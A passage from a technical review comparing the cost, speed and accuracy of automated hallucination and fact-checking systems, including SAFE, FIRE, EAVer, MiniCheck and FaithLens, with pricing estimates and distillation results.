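These results fit the ablation, in which decomposition helped only when the model also had to find evidence. A capable model probably checks the separate facts in a sentence without being told to. Requiring every fact to pass also makes a checker stricter. If a model wrongly flags 3% of sound facts, and its errors are independent, it will reject 8.7% of sound claims that contain three facts (1 − 0.97³).

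Decomposition is still useful for showing a user which part of a sentence is wrong. A checker that has to search for its own evidence may also need it to look for each fact separately.

### What CLATTER adds to the bill

Eliav and colleagues acknowledge that CLATTER uses "significantly more tokens", but publish no counts. Their prompts allow a rough estimate. The instructions are about 190 words, or 250 tokens. The model also has to write out about three sub-claims, each with a quotation and a label, and then discuss combinations of them, which might take 250 tokens more than a short verdict.

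On GPT-6 Astra, a check with 2,000 input tokens and a 200-token verdict costs 3 cents. CLATTER's extra input would add 0.25 cents and its extra output 1.25 cents, raising the price by half, to 4.5 cents. Checking three facts in separate requests would cost about 9 cents, plus the cost of splitting the claim.

If CLATTER raised accuracy by 3.76 points, as it did on average for the reasoning models, each additional correct label would cost about 40 cents. With a gain of 1 point, as for Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would cost $1.50. That may be worth paying to check a medical summary, but hardly to check casual conversation.

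The estimate leaves out hidden reasoning. A reasoning model might work through the steps in its hidden reasoning and then write them out again in its answer. An extra 1,000 hidden tokens would add 5 cents per check, more than three times the estimated cost of the instructions and visible text. But the steps might instead replace less orderly hidden reasoning of the same length, which would add no cost. A developer can find out by comparing token counts with and without the instructions on a few hundred checks.

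The extra text also delays the verdict. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens per second, 250 more tokens add two and a half seconds.

### The same model with and without reasoning

CLATTER changes how a model reasons, but a developer also has to decide whether to pay for a reasoning model at all. The cleanest evidence comes from Si and colleagues, who ran DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning off and on, using the same claims and prompt. Reasoning raised its macro-F1 by 7.6 points for an extra 40 cents per 1,200 checks. If macro-F1 roughly approximates accuracy, that is about 90 more correct labels, at less than half a cent each.

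The prompt told every general-purpose model to think step by step and summarise the document before giving a verdict, so the model did not answer immediately even with reasoning off. This probably helps explain why switching reasoning on raised the cost by only half. A prompt that asked only for a label would have been cheaper, but the verdicts might have been less accurate.

Si and colleagues also ran the models with a second prompt, which asked for an explanation as well as a verdict. With this prompt, reasoning raised DeepSeek's score by 5.7 points, from 76.5 to 82.2. Under both prompts, the gain varied widely between datasets. It ranged from 7 to 21 points on summaries of news articles and interviews, but was about 1 point or less on Reveal, whose claims are reasoning steps, and on FactCheck-GPT, whose claims are already single facts. Each dataset has only about 100 claims, so these figures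 are imprecise, but they suggest that reasoning helps most with sentences that combine several facts.

HoVer doesn't fit this pattern. Its claims draw on several articles, yet reasoning added only 3 points with the first prompt and nothing with the second.

OpenAI's reasoning model o1, however, scored only 0.7 points higher than GPT-4o, and it cost $140.60 for 1,200 checks, against $7.30 for GPT-4o. At face value, each additional correct label cost about $16. This is good evidence that o1 was poor value for this task, but not much evidence about reasoning itself, because the two models also differ in price and in other ways.

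Seo and colleagues provide two better-matched pairs. They tested Llama-3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B alongside versions of the same models further trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. On the cleaned labels, this training raised Llama's macro-F1 from 78.1 to 81.7 and Qwen's from 81.2 to 82.9. These gains are smaller than DeepSeek-V3.2's but larger than o1's lead over GPT-4o.

Worked examples can replace some of this reasoning. On the cleaned LLM-AggreFact claims, Llama-3.3 scored 77.7 without examples and its reasoning version scored 81.7. With nine examples in the prompt, the ordinary model scored 86.8, above the reasoning version without them. The reasoning version rose to 87.9 with the same number of examples, so its lead shrank from 4 points to about 1. Repeating examples in each prompt costs little, so a developer should probably try them before paying for more reasoning.

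Training may make written reasoning unnecessary for a small checker. Seo and colleagues trained ClearCheck, a checker with 8 billion parameters, to answer either directly or after writing out its reasoning. It scored 83.8 both ways. A version trained only on direct answers scored 80.9, so learning to write out reasoning seems to have improved ClearCheck's direct answers.

Si and colleagues found the opposite with their own 8-billion-parameter checker. At an early stage of training, a version that reasoned before giving its explanation and verdict scored 82.6, while one that went straight to the explanation scored 75.8. The second version may have scored so much lower because its training included no reasoning. ClearCheck was trained on answers both with and without reasoning.

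### How much reasoning to buy

Two 2026 studies compared levels of reasoning effort on related tasks, though neither tested hallucination checking. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, language models graded mathematical proofs, which also requires reading a text closely for errors.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the high setting raised reasoning from about 2,400 tokens per proof to about 10,400, and the cost of 200 gradings from $7.07 to $28.61. Ten verdicts changed, but agreement on which proofs should pass stayed at 84.0%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, agreement rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at the highest setting. How much reasoning is worth paying for therefore depends on the model, and the default can already be enough.

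*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) found a similar plateau in question answering. On MedXpertQA, a set of medical questions, a model called Luna scored 53.4% at low effort, using 331 output tokens per question, and 53.0% at high effort, using 924. Nearly two thirds of the high-effort output therefore brought no gain in accuracy. The effect of higher effort on accuracy differed between benchmarks, so a setting chosen on one kind of text may be wrong for another.

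The same study tested a more elaborate way to save money, in which a second model answers from a shortened version of a reasoning model's steps. Running Luna at low effort was cheaper than this method in all 28 comparisons and at least as accurate in 18. For a developer with a labelled sample of claims, a lower effort setting is easier to test first.

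## FActScore and SAFE: checking claims against search results

CLATTER needs a document to quote from. A user who asks a chatbot for a biography usually doesn't supply one, so the checker has to search for evidence. Splitting an answer into facts is more useful here than when the source is given, because search engines work best with one specific question at a time. But each fact then adds its own cost.

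In most checkers of this kind, a language model extracts the facts from the answer and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, because "he won it in 1986" is too vague to search for. The checker then searches for evidence, the labelling model checks each fact against the results, and a simple rule combines the verdicts.

### FActScore: biographies against Wikipedia

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern. Their unit is the atomic fact, a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. An answer's score is the share of its atomic facts that a chosen knowledge source supports:

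score = supported facts / all facts in the answer

A model's FActScore is its average score over the answers it gives. Refusals and omissions don't lower the average, so a model can raise its FActScore by writing less.

Min and colleagues asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people and hired freelance fact-checkers to compare every fact with Wikipedia. The scores were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which searches the web before answering. Human checking cost $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version. A retrieval program picks five passages of up to 256 tokens each from the person's Wikipedia page. The labelling model takes one fact and all five passages as input and labels the fact true or false.

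The table gives three labelling models' F1 scores for finding the unsupported facts in ChatGPT's biographies. A checker that flagged every fact as unsupported would score 58.3.

| Labelling model | Without passages | With passages |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 20.0 | 42.1 |
| LLaMA 7B, trained to follow instructions | 52.2 | 61.9 |
| ChatGPT | 25.4 | 80.2 |

Evidence helped every model, and it helped ChatGPT most. Without passages, ChatGPT judged its own claims from memory and accepted about 90% of them. The larger LLaMA stayed below a baseline that flags every claim, even when given passages from the right page, so evidence cannot make up for a poor labelling model.

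A checker can estimate an average accurately while misjudging many individual facts. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, combined with a statistical test of each word, estimated ChatGPT's FActScore at 58.7%, almost exactly the human figure. Its F1 on individual facts was only 70.5, but its misses and false alarms cancelled out. ChatGPT, when used as the checker, judged individual facts better but tended to accept them, and its estimate was too high at 65.1%. A cheap labelling model may therefore be good enough for ranking chatbots, but not for warning a user about a particular sentence.

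### SAFE: up to 13 calls per fact

Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in 2024. It uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia, so it can check answers on many more subjects. A language model extracts the facts from an answer, rewrites each one to stand alone and decides whether it is relevant to the user's question. For each relevant fact, the model searches up to five times, reading the results before it writes the next query, and then gives a verdict.

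SAFE makes up to 13 calls to check one relevant fact, according to *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Two are for rewriting the fact and testing its relevance, five for writing queries, five for searching and one for the verdict. The relevance test saves money on the facts it removes, but SAFE cannot flag hallucinations among them, and *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) cites an earlier criticism that the test discards many facts a checker could have verified.

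### The price of one biography

The biographies in FActScore have 110 to 150 words and contain 26 to 41 facts. *MiniCheck* calculates that comparing each fact with five documents, one at a time, takes 130 to 205 checks. FActScore puts all five passages into one prompt, so it needs only 26 to 41 calls for the verdicts.

The next table shows the cost of checking a biography with 35 facts, about the average for ChatGPT, at the November 2026 rates for GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra and $10 per thousand web searches. The estimates assume 256 tokens per passage, 120 for the fact and instructions, and 5 for a verdict. For SAFE, they assume an average of 600 input and 100 output tokens per model call. They exclude the cost of extracting the facts.

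| Design | Model calls | Web searches | Luna | Astra | Astra, 1,000 hidden tokens per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, five passages per call | 35 | 0 | $0.005 | $0.50 | $2.25 |
| One passage per call | 175 | 0 | $0.007 | $0.70 | $9.45 |
| SAFE with all five searches | 280 | 175 | $1.78 | $4.83 | $18.83 |

Checking the passages separately adds 20 cents on Astra if the verdicts are short, but more than $7 if the model reasons before each one. With Luna, search accounts for $1.75 of SAFE's $1.78 cost, so an even cheaper model would save almost nothing.

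To stay within budget, *FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google searches with retrieval from Wikipedia. Its counts of supported facts per answer had a correlation of 0.93 with SAFE's. The correlation for unsupported facts was lower, at 0.82, so the substitute was less reliable on the facts that matter most for catching hallucinations.

### Cheaper than people

SAFE became known for a comparison with human annotators on roughly 16,000 facts, described in VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*. According to DailyAI, SAFE used GPT-3.5-turbo, agreed with 72% of the human labels and was right in 76% of the disagreements. It also cost a twentieth as much as the annotators. Min and colleagues paid $4 per biography, and a twentieth of that is 20 cents.

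These percentages imply that SAFE was right about at most 93% of the facts and the annotators about at most 79%. Both figures would be lower if they sometimes made the same mistake. The researchers called this performance "superhuman". According to BTW Media's *Google's DeepMind unveils a superhuman AI system*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that the word might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker. Expert fact-checkers would have been a harder comparison.

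The lower cost of automatic checking matters to researchers who would otherwise have to hire people. Min and colleagues scored 6,500 biographies automatically and estimated that human checking would have cost $26,000. At 20 cents per biography, automatic checking would cost $1,300.

A chat service would never have paid people to check every answer, so it has to compare the cost of checking with the cost of writing. A 150-word biography is about 200 tokens, which cost 1 cent on GPT-6 Astra, so a 20-cent check makes the answer cost 21 times as much. Checking a million such answers a day would cost $200,000 daily. If Astra were also the labelling model, the SAFE design in the table would cost more per biography than the freelancers did in 2023.

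### Searching only when unsure

SAFE searches even for facts that any large language model knows. Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *FIRE*, let the labelling model decide whether it needs to. Given a claim c, the evidence E collected so far and the model's own knowledge k, each step has one of two results:

f(c, E, k) = a final answer if the model is confident, or a new search query if it is not

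E is empty at first, so the model can settle an easy claim without searching. Otherwise the checker runs a search, adds the results to E and prompts the model again. It forces a verdict after a maximum number of searches, and it can stop early if the model keeps writing similar queries.

Xie and colleagues ran FIRE and SAFE on the same 559 claims from three datasets. The last column shows the published F1 scores for false claims, averaged over the datasets.

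| Checker | Labelling model | Model cost | Search cost | Hours | F1, false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | GPT-4o | $6.34 | $2.93 | 4.6 | 67 |
| FIRE | GPT-4o | $3.35 | $0.60 | 1.3 | 66 |
| FIRE, search disabled | GPT-4o | $1.70 | none | 1.0 | 64 |
| SAFE | GPT-4o-mini | $0.43 | $2.93 | 4.3 | 61 |
| FIRE | GPT-4o-mini | $0.14 | $0.20 | 1.3 | 61 |
| FIRE, search disabled | GPT-4o-mini | $0.11 | none | 1.3 | 53 |

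Xie and colleagues report that FIRE reduces model costs by a factor of 7.6 and search costs by a factor of 16.5, averaged over several rival checkers, all using GPT-4o-mini. Compared with SAFE alone, FIRE reduces these costs by factors of about 3 and 15 with GPT-4o-mini, and 2 and 5 with GPT-4o. At the 2024 prices in the table, checking 35 claims would cost about 2 cents with the cheapest version of FIRE that searches and 21 cents with the matching version of SAFE.

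On FacTool-QA, whose claims seem to need rarer knowledge, FIRE with GPT-4o-mini did much worse than the average suggests. It caught 59% of the false claims, while SAFE caught 79%, so FIRE missed about 11 more of the dataset's 56 false claims. GPT-4o-mini sometimes gave a confident verdict when it should have searched. FIRE did better on another dataset, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms.

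Written reasoning affects search costs too. When Xie and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini not to write out its reasoning, the cost of running the model halved to 7 cents, but it became less confident and searched more. Search cost tripled to 59 cents, so the total nearly doubled. The same instruction saved money with GPT-4o because its tokens cost much more and it searched only slightly more.

The choice of labelling model mattered less than in the tests without search, at least among commercial models. On 631 development claims, OpenAI's o1-preview had an F1 of 69 for false claims and cost $145.66, while GPT-4o-mini had an F1 of 67 and cost $0.19. Two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, scored 57 and 50.

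*FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to whole answers. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), the method extracts facts from larger chunks of text, so it needs fewer extraction calls. It then accepts the labelling model's own verdict on a fact only if the model's confidence is very high. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) gives the threshold as 0.995. For the remaining facts, the method downloads full web pages instead of relying on search-engine snippets. Reading more text per search offsets part of the saving from running fewer searches.

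### One pass for the whole answer

Another approach is to handle many facts at once. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) builds on VeriScore, a checker that skips opinions, advice and other unverifiable statements. For a typical answer of 14 sentences with 23 verifiable facts, VeriScore makes 14 calls to extract the facts, 23 searches and 23 calls to judge them. These 60 calls take about 100 seconds.

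VeriFastScore uses each sentence of the answer as a search query, so it makes 14 searches instead of 23. It joins all the snippets into one text of about 4,000 tokens. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters then reads the answer and the snippets, and lists and labels the facts in a single call.

The model needed special training for this. GPT-4o, with three worked examples in the prompt, failed to extract any facts from 29% of the answers, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.33 with VeriScore's. Rajendhran and colleagues trained their model on about 9,000 answers that VeriScore had labelled. At 60 calls per answer, making those labels would take roughly half a million calls, but a developer has to make them only once.

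Rajendhran and colleagues report that VeriFastScore is 6.6 times faster overall, but the speedup calculated from their average times is about 4.5. Searching fell from 21.4 to 13.5 seconds and the model's work from 83 to 9.5. Together these cut the total from about 104 seconds to 23, which is still too slow for live chat.

VeriFastScore's scores for whole answers correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80. It gave the same label to 66% of VeriScore's facts, a different label to 17.6%, and missed 15%. These figures measure how closely it agrees with VeriScore, which also makes mistakes. Zheng and colleagues found that VeriFastScore scored higher than VeriScore on a benchmark with human labels, with a macro-F1 of 65.0 against 60.9.

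EAVer, the checker that Zheng and colleagues built in 2026, further reduces the number of searches by grouping related facts. If an answer contains five facts about the same battle, EAVer can run one search for all of them and keep a short note of the results. It searches only for groups that contain a fact it is uncertain about. Zheng and colleagues trained it on 1,447 worked demonstrations from Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model.

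The table gives their results on the benchmark with human labels. The number of searches is an average over two benchmarks, and the search cost is again based on $10 per thousand searches.

| Checker | Searches per answer | Search cost | Macro-F1 | Unsupported facts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, GPT-4.1 | 106.9 | $1.07 | 62.1 | 65.6% |
| FIRE, GPT-4.1 | 37.7 | $0.38 | 69.3 | 48.1% |
| VeriFastScore, 8B | 15.6 | $0.16 | 65.0 | 36.3% |
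| EAVer, 8B | 3.1 | $0.03 | 74.1 | 35.9% |
| GPT-4.1 without search | 0 | none | 70.7 | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | none | 72.2 | 42.1% |

EAVer had the best macro-F1 and its searches cost 3 cents, but it still accepted more than a third of the unsupported facts. GPT-4.1 scored higher from memory than it did in SAFE with over 100 searches. Claude Opus 4.8, also working from memory, beat every search-based checker except EAVer. A stronger labelling model can therefore replace much of the searching when the facts are old enough for it to have learned them.

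A weakness of the comparison is that FIRE's and EAVer's scores cover different selections of facts. The checkers extracted facts differently, and Zheng and colleagues scored only the facts that matched an entry in the human list. FIRE's list matched especially poorly.

Checkers that search only when the model is unsure also depend on how well its confidence predicts its errors. EAVer's verdicts were right for 85.1% of the facts it marked as high-confidence, 67.3% of the medium ones and 80.4% of the low ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that medium-confidence facts seem familiar but are easy to misjudge. A search for "Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922" finds pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922, and the model can easily confuse the two. Low-confidence facts often contain rare names, which make queries precise. The high-confidence errors are the hardest to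 fix because EAVer may never search for those facts.

### Missing evidence and misread evidence

A wrong verdict can come from the search or from the labelling model, and fixing each requires different spending. Min and colleagues examined 30 errors that ChatGPT made when checking facts against retrieved passages. In 70% of them, no passage contained direct evidence. In 17%, other passages distracted the model, and in only 3% it had the right passage and misjudged the fact without being distracted.

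Better retrieval software made almost no difference in their tests. The problem is often that the source doesn't mention the fact. For example, a checker may have to read a whole page to show that an actor did not appear in a film, because five short passages can't establish that. FaStFact's full pages should help with such cases, but they use more input tokens.

A labelling model can also ignore good evidence. A Wikipedia passage called the architect Samuel Oboh Canadian, but with or without retrieved passages, the LLaMA-based checker accepted the claim that he is Nigerian, apparently because of his name.

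Xie and colleagues sorted 135 of FIRE's errors and found more varied causes. They attributed 44 to bad claims or wrong labels in the datasets and 15 to debatable opinions. Of the remaining 76, 30 came from missing or inaccurate outside evidence, 16 from incorrect information stored in the model, 4 from a lack of expert knowledge and 26 from faulty reasoning. A better search engine would not have prevented the reasoning errors that came from excessive strictness, such as treating "Word-Cross Puzzle" and "FUN Word-Cross Puzzle" as different games.

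The clearest way to separate the two faults is to give the labelling model the correct evidence and count the errors that remain. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) did this with small samples from two sets of claims.

| Evidence | AVeriTeC, 63 claims | ClimateCheck, 55 claims |
|---|---|---|
| One round of retrieval | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Up to two rounds, as in FIRE | 47.6% | 56.4% |
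| Correct evidence supplied | 87.3% | 70.9% |

On AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims, giving the model correct evidence raised accuracy by 40 points over the FIRE-style method, so search was the main problem. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* concludes that retrieval limits such systems more than the labelling model does. The ClimateCheck results don't fit that conclusion, because correct evidence added only 14.5 points and the model still got 29% of the claims wrong.

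That test used basic word matching for retrieval. With live web search, a small model can do much better. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) reached 76.4% on AVeriTeC with a 4-billion-parameter model that plans its queries, summarises the results and searches again if they are insufficient. This was higher than earlier systems with Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o had scored. For claims like these, a developer may gain more by improving the search than by paying for a larger labelling model.

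### Claims less than a day old

Recent events are the hardest case because the labelling model was not trained on them and little evidence exists yet. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) describes RealTiCheck, a system for checking claims about such events. It searches the web for related news, uses language models for narrow tasks such as judging the evidence, and combines the results into a verdict.

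RealTiCheck reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 on existing benchmarks. Keeping only relevant documents as evidence improved macro-F1 by 14.7%, keeping only mainstream news improved it by 5.9%, and doing both improved it by 19.1%.

Arya and colleagues then hired seven professional fact-checkers for six days to judge 174 claims, each published within the previous 24 hours. They compared the fact-checkers' verdicts with RealTiCheck's, using several thresholds for how much of the evidence had to support a claim. These thresholds are stricter than the rule in *MiniCheck*, which requires only one supporting document.

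With a 75% threshold, the professionals agreed with 88% of RealTiCheck's "supported" verdicts. A 25% threshold gave the best balance between precision and recall, with an F1 of 0.83 for supported claims. The F1 was 0.87 on claims where the professionals were unanimous, so some of the apparent errors were on claims they disagreed about. A simple majority vote among the documents often did worse than a tuned threshold.

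A professional verdict can take hours or days, so an automatic first pass could help a newsroom decide which claims to examine. But these scores are for the supported claims, and a checker can have a high F1 on that class while missing many falsehoods if most of the claims are true. The claims also came from public misinformation rather than from chatbots. A developer who wants to catch a chatbot's hallucinations about current events would need to measure recall on that chatbot's false statements.

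## MiniCheck and FaithLens: small checkers trained by large models

Most of the checkers described so far call a strong labelling model for every claim. Distillation instead uses the strong model once, to make training data for a small model that then does the checking. VeriFastScore and EAVer were both made this way, but researchers have studied distillation longer for checking claims against a supplied document, where the small model does not need to search for evidence.

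In ordinary distillation, a strong model labels real examples and a small model learns to give the same labels. MiniCheck (2024) instead used GPT-4 to write examples in a way that largely fixed the label in advance. There were few realistic examples to label, and GPT-4, the best labelling model MiniCheck had, was often wrong on this task, so its labels would have passed many errors on to the small model.

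### Writing a document to fit a claim

One example in *MiniCheck* starts from a Wikipedia sentence stating that more than 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which has a capacity of 3,000. GPT-3.5 splits this into two facts, one about the number of people and one about the capacity. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only together. For the capacity, one sentence gives the stadium's old capacity of 1,500 and the other mentions a renovation that doubled it. GPT-4 then writes a short news article that includes all four sentences without drawing any conclusion from them. A reader has to double 1,500 to see that the article supports the original sentence.

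To make a negative example, GPT-4 writes the article again without one of the sentences. If the article leaves out the renovation, nothing in it suggests that the stadium holds 3,000, so the label is "not supported". The two articles use nearly the same words, so a model can't tell them apart by looking for words from the claim.

Leaving out a sentence doesn't always remove the support, because the other sentences may imply the same fact. The developers therefore used GPT-4 to check each negative example and discarded the 53% that still supported the claim. They gave it only the remaining sentence of the pair and the claim's other facts, because it makes fewer mistakes with short texts than with whole articles.

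Each article provides several examples because it can be paired with different combinations of facts. The article without the renovation, for instance, still supports the shorter claim that more than 5,000 members of the caravan were staying at the stadium. The developers turned about 400 Wikipedia sentences into 7,000 examples this way. The same claim can appear with both labels, so the small model has to compare it with the document.

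The developers made another 7,000 examples from about 300 real news articles, which are closer to what a checker will read than invented articles are. GPT-4 summarises a third of an article in one sentence. A program then deletes that passage's sentences one at a time, and GPT-4 checks which facts in the summary still follow from the remaining sentences.

GPT-4 does some labelling in both procedures, and some of its labels are wrong. Three of the developers labelled 80 examples by hand and settled their disagreements by discussion. The automatic labels matched the agreed labels for 80% of the examples built from Wikipedia and 78% of those built from news. The human annotators, working alone, matched them for 85% and 88%.

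### GPT-4's accuracy for 24 cents

The best of the original MiniCheck models has 770 million parameters and was trained on the 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 from ANLI, a collection of entailment problems that people wrote to mislead language models. Its balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact's 13,000 claims was 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Running the whole test cost $0.24 on a rented GPU and $107 with GPT-4, about 450 times as much.

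The same model scored 59.9 when trained on the ANLI examples alone, so the synthetic examples added almost 15 points. They also raised AlignScore's score from 70.4 to 72.7, although that checker had already been trained on 4.7 million examples.

The small model's accuracy depends on how its developers use the strong model, as well as on how capable that model is. The developers also tried asking GPT-4 for a finished article or an altered summary in a single step. One model trained on such examples did worse than chance on test examples from the longer procedure.

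The price comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4, which can label all the sentences of a summary in one call. On two sets of summaries, this cut its cost from $16.70 to $6.72 with almost no change in accuracy. For similar summaries, GPT-4 would cost about 180 times as much as MiniCheck instead of 450 times. The 450-fold difference remains when each claim has its own sources.

### FaithLens: teaching a small model to explain

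MiniCheck returns a score without reasons. In December 2025, Si and colleagues introduced FaithLens, a version of Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters that writes its reasoning, then an explanation for the user, then a verdict. They started from public examples that had labels but no explanations. Of these, 35,554 came from ANLI and MiniCheck's synthetic data, and 16,714 came from *FactCG* (2025), which uses graphs of related facts to build claims that take several steps to check.

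DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning on, wrote its reasoning, an explanation and its own verdict for each of the 35,554 examples. Si and colleagues chose it over models such as o3 because FaithLens was supposed to learn from the reasoning, which is hidden in those models. They then used three filters to remove two thirds of the examples.

| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's verdict differs from the known label | 14,258 | 21,296 |
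| The explanation doesn't make the right label more likely | 4,363 | 16,933 |
| The example doesn't help with enough other kinds of claim | 5,004 | 11,929 |

The test of explanations uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Si and colleagues gave Llama-3.1 8B the document, the claim and DeepSeek's reasoning, and measured the perplexity of the correct label with and without the explanation. They kept an example if:

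perplexity(label | document, claim, reasoning, explanation) < perplexity(label | document, claim, reasoning)

The last filter is meant to keep the data varied. Si and colleagues grouped the examples into ten clusters by meaning and took the most central example from each. They kept a candidate only if showing it to Llama as a worked example lowered the perplexity of the correct label for at least five of those ten central examples.

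Llama first learned to imitate the 11,929 remaining examples. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. For each of the 16,714 multi-step examples, the model wrote seven answers, and each received a reward:

reward = correct verdict + helpful explanation + correct format

Each term is 0 or 1. An explanation counts as helpful if an ordinary Llama-3.1 8B, given the document, the claim and the explanation, reaches the correct verdict. Suppose two answers rightly reject the claim about the stadium. The first points out that the article gives a capacity of 1,500 and mentions no enlargement, and Llama then rejects the claim too. The second just calls the claim inaccurate, and Llama still accepts it. If both answers have the right format, the first earns 3 points and the second earns 2.

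The reader has to be weak for this to work. When Si and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the reader, the quality of the explanations fell from 90.4 to 86.5 out of 100, probably because a strong model can find the right verdict despite a bad explanation. Even with a weak reader, an explanation that confidently states the correct verdict could earn the reward without giving any evidence, because the reader may simply copy the verdict.

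### Results and ablations

FaithLens averaged a macro-F1 of 86.4 on the twelve datasets, against 86.1 for GPT-5.2. Checking the 1,200 claims cost about 10 cents, compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2. Smaller Qwen2.5 models trained the same way scored 83.4 with 3 billion parameters and 84.9 with 7 billion.

GPT-4.1 graded the explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness. FaithLens averaged 90.4, above GPT-4o's 84.1 and below GPT-5.2's 94.4. Three students also compared its explanations with GPT-4o's for 120 claims. They found FaithLens's more informative in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%, but GPT-4o's slightly easier to read. GPT-4.1 graded only explanations of correct verdicts, so its grades don't show how persuasive FaithLens is when it is wrong. A fluent explanation could make a user trust a mistake.

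The table gives the scores after Si and colleagues removed parts of the training.

| Version | Macro-F1 | Explanation quality |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 86.4 | 90.4 |
| No filters | 81.2 | 82.3 |
| No check against known labels | 83.5 | 86.0 |
| No filter for explanations | 85.8 | 83.4 |
| No filter for variety | 85.0 | 89.3 |
| No reinforcement learning | 82.6 | 83.8 |
| No reward for explanations | 85.7 | 84.7 |
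| Reinforcement learning only | 83.4 | 88.1 |
| All 52,000 examples, labels only | 79.1 | none |

Filtering added 5.2 points to the score and reinforcement learning added 3.8. Most of the benefit of filtering seems to come from the check against known labels, since removing that filter alone lowered the score the most.

The last row shows that model size alone helps little. The FactCG checker, which has 435 million parameters, was trained on the same 52,000 examples and scored 78.2. Llama-3.1 is almost twenty times larger but scored only 0.9 points higher when trained on labels alone. Written reasoning, better examples and rewards added another 7.3 points.

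### How the student passes its teacher

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 84.4 on the same datasets, two points below FaithLens, which had learned from its text. FaithLens could outperform DeepSeek because the labels came from elsewhere. Si and colleagues removed examples where DeepSeek's verdict differed from the known label, which caught most of its errors. FaithLens therefore imitated DeepSeek's reasoning mainly where it had led to the right answer. During reinforcement learning, FaithLens didn't imitate DeepSeek, and its reward depended on the known labels.

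Neither stage alone was enough to match DeepSeek. The model scored 82.6 without reinforcement learning and 83.4 with only reinforcement learning. The second score shows that a small model trained on enough labelled claims can come within a point of DeepSeek without using any of DeepSeek's explanations.

DeepSeek disagreed with 40% of these labels, many more than its test score would suggest. If about a fifth of MiniCheck's 14,000 synthetic labels are wrong, as the hand check suggests, those wrong labels account for at most 3,000 of the 14,258 disagreements. Many of the others probably came from ANLI problems that misled DeepSeek as well. The filter therefore removes hard examples along with bad labels, as Si and colleagues acknowledge. It also keeps any wrong label that DeepSeek agrees with.

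A strong labelling model is now needed mostly during training. GPT-4 wrote and checked MiniCheck's examples, GPT-4o helped construct the multi-step ones, and DeepSeek wrote the explanations. People supplied the ANLI problems. Each model had an easier job than the finished checker, because writing an article with a known gap is easier than finding an unknown gap in someone else's article. This is how GPT-4's labels could help train a better checker than GPT-4 itself, which would be mediocre by current standards.

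Si and colleagues did not repeat the training with a weaker or stronger teacher, so their results do not show how much DeepSeek's ability mattered.

### Parity with GPT-5.2

FaithLens's lead of 0.3 points over GPT-5.2 amounts to about four claims, too few to establish which checker is better. GPT-5.2 scored higher on seven of the twelve datasets, FaithLens on four, and they tied on HoVer. FaithLens's higher average comes mainly from two sets of summaries, where it led by 6 and 7 points.

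It is also unclear which labels Si and colleagues used in this comparison, but the scores on one dataset, FactCheck-GPT, provide a clue. Seo and colleagues started with 100 claims from it and kept 92 after cleaning. FaithLens has a macro-F1 of 92.4 and GPT-5.2 has 93.5, which are exactly the scores that 85 and 86 correct labels out of 92 would give if the errors were split evenly between the two classes. The scores that Si and colleagues copied for GPT-4o and o1, 86.0 and 85.0, fit 100 claims.

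Si and colleagues therefore seem to have scored FaithLens and GPT-5.2 on the cleaned labels, so that comparison is probably fair, though the comparison with earlier small checkers probably isn't. The last column of the next table gives averages over the same twelve datasets, calculated from the cleaned results that Seo and colleagues published.

| Checker | Si and colleagues | Cleaned labels |
|---|---|---|
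| Llama-3.1 8B | 56.3 | 61.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 80.7 | 85.1 |
| ClearCheck 8B | 80.1 | 86.3 |
| o1 with nine worked examples | 85.1 | 90.3 |
| FaithLens 8B | 86.4 | |

On this reading, FaithLens is about as accurate as ClearCheck, which appeared six months earlier, and its main contributions are better explanations and the use of public training data. A large model with worked examples is still ahead by about 4 points. Si and colleagues didn't give GPT-5.2 any examples in their comparison, so FaithLens matched the accuracy that GPT-5.2 reaches with a basic prompt, which may be some way below its best.

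### The conflicting scores for MiniCheck

Eliav and colleagues compared CLATTER with MiniCheck, which did very badly in their tests. Their MiniCheck scores are far below those in two other studies of the same three datasets.

| Study | Model size | Claims per dataset | ClaimVerify | LFQA | TofuEval interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MiniCheck* | 770 million | 726 to 1,911 | 74.6 | 85.2 | 73.6 |
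| Seo and colleagues | 7 billion | about 90 | 88.6 | 93.3 | 80.4 |
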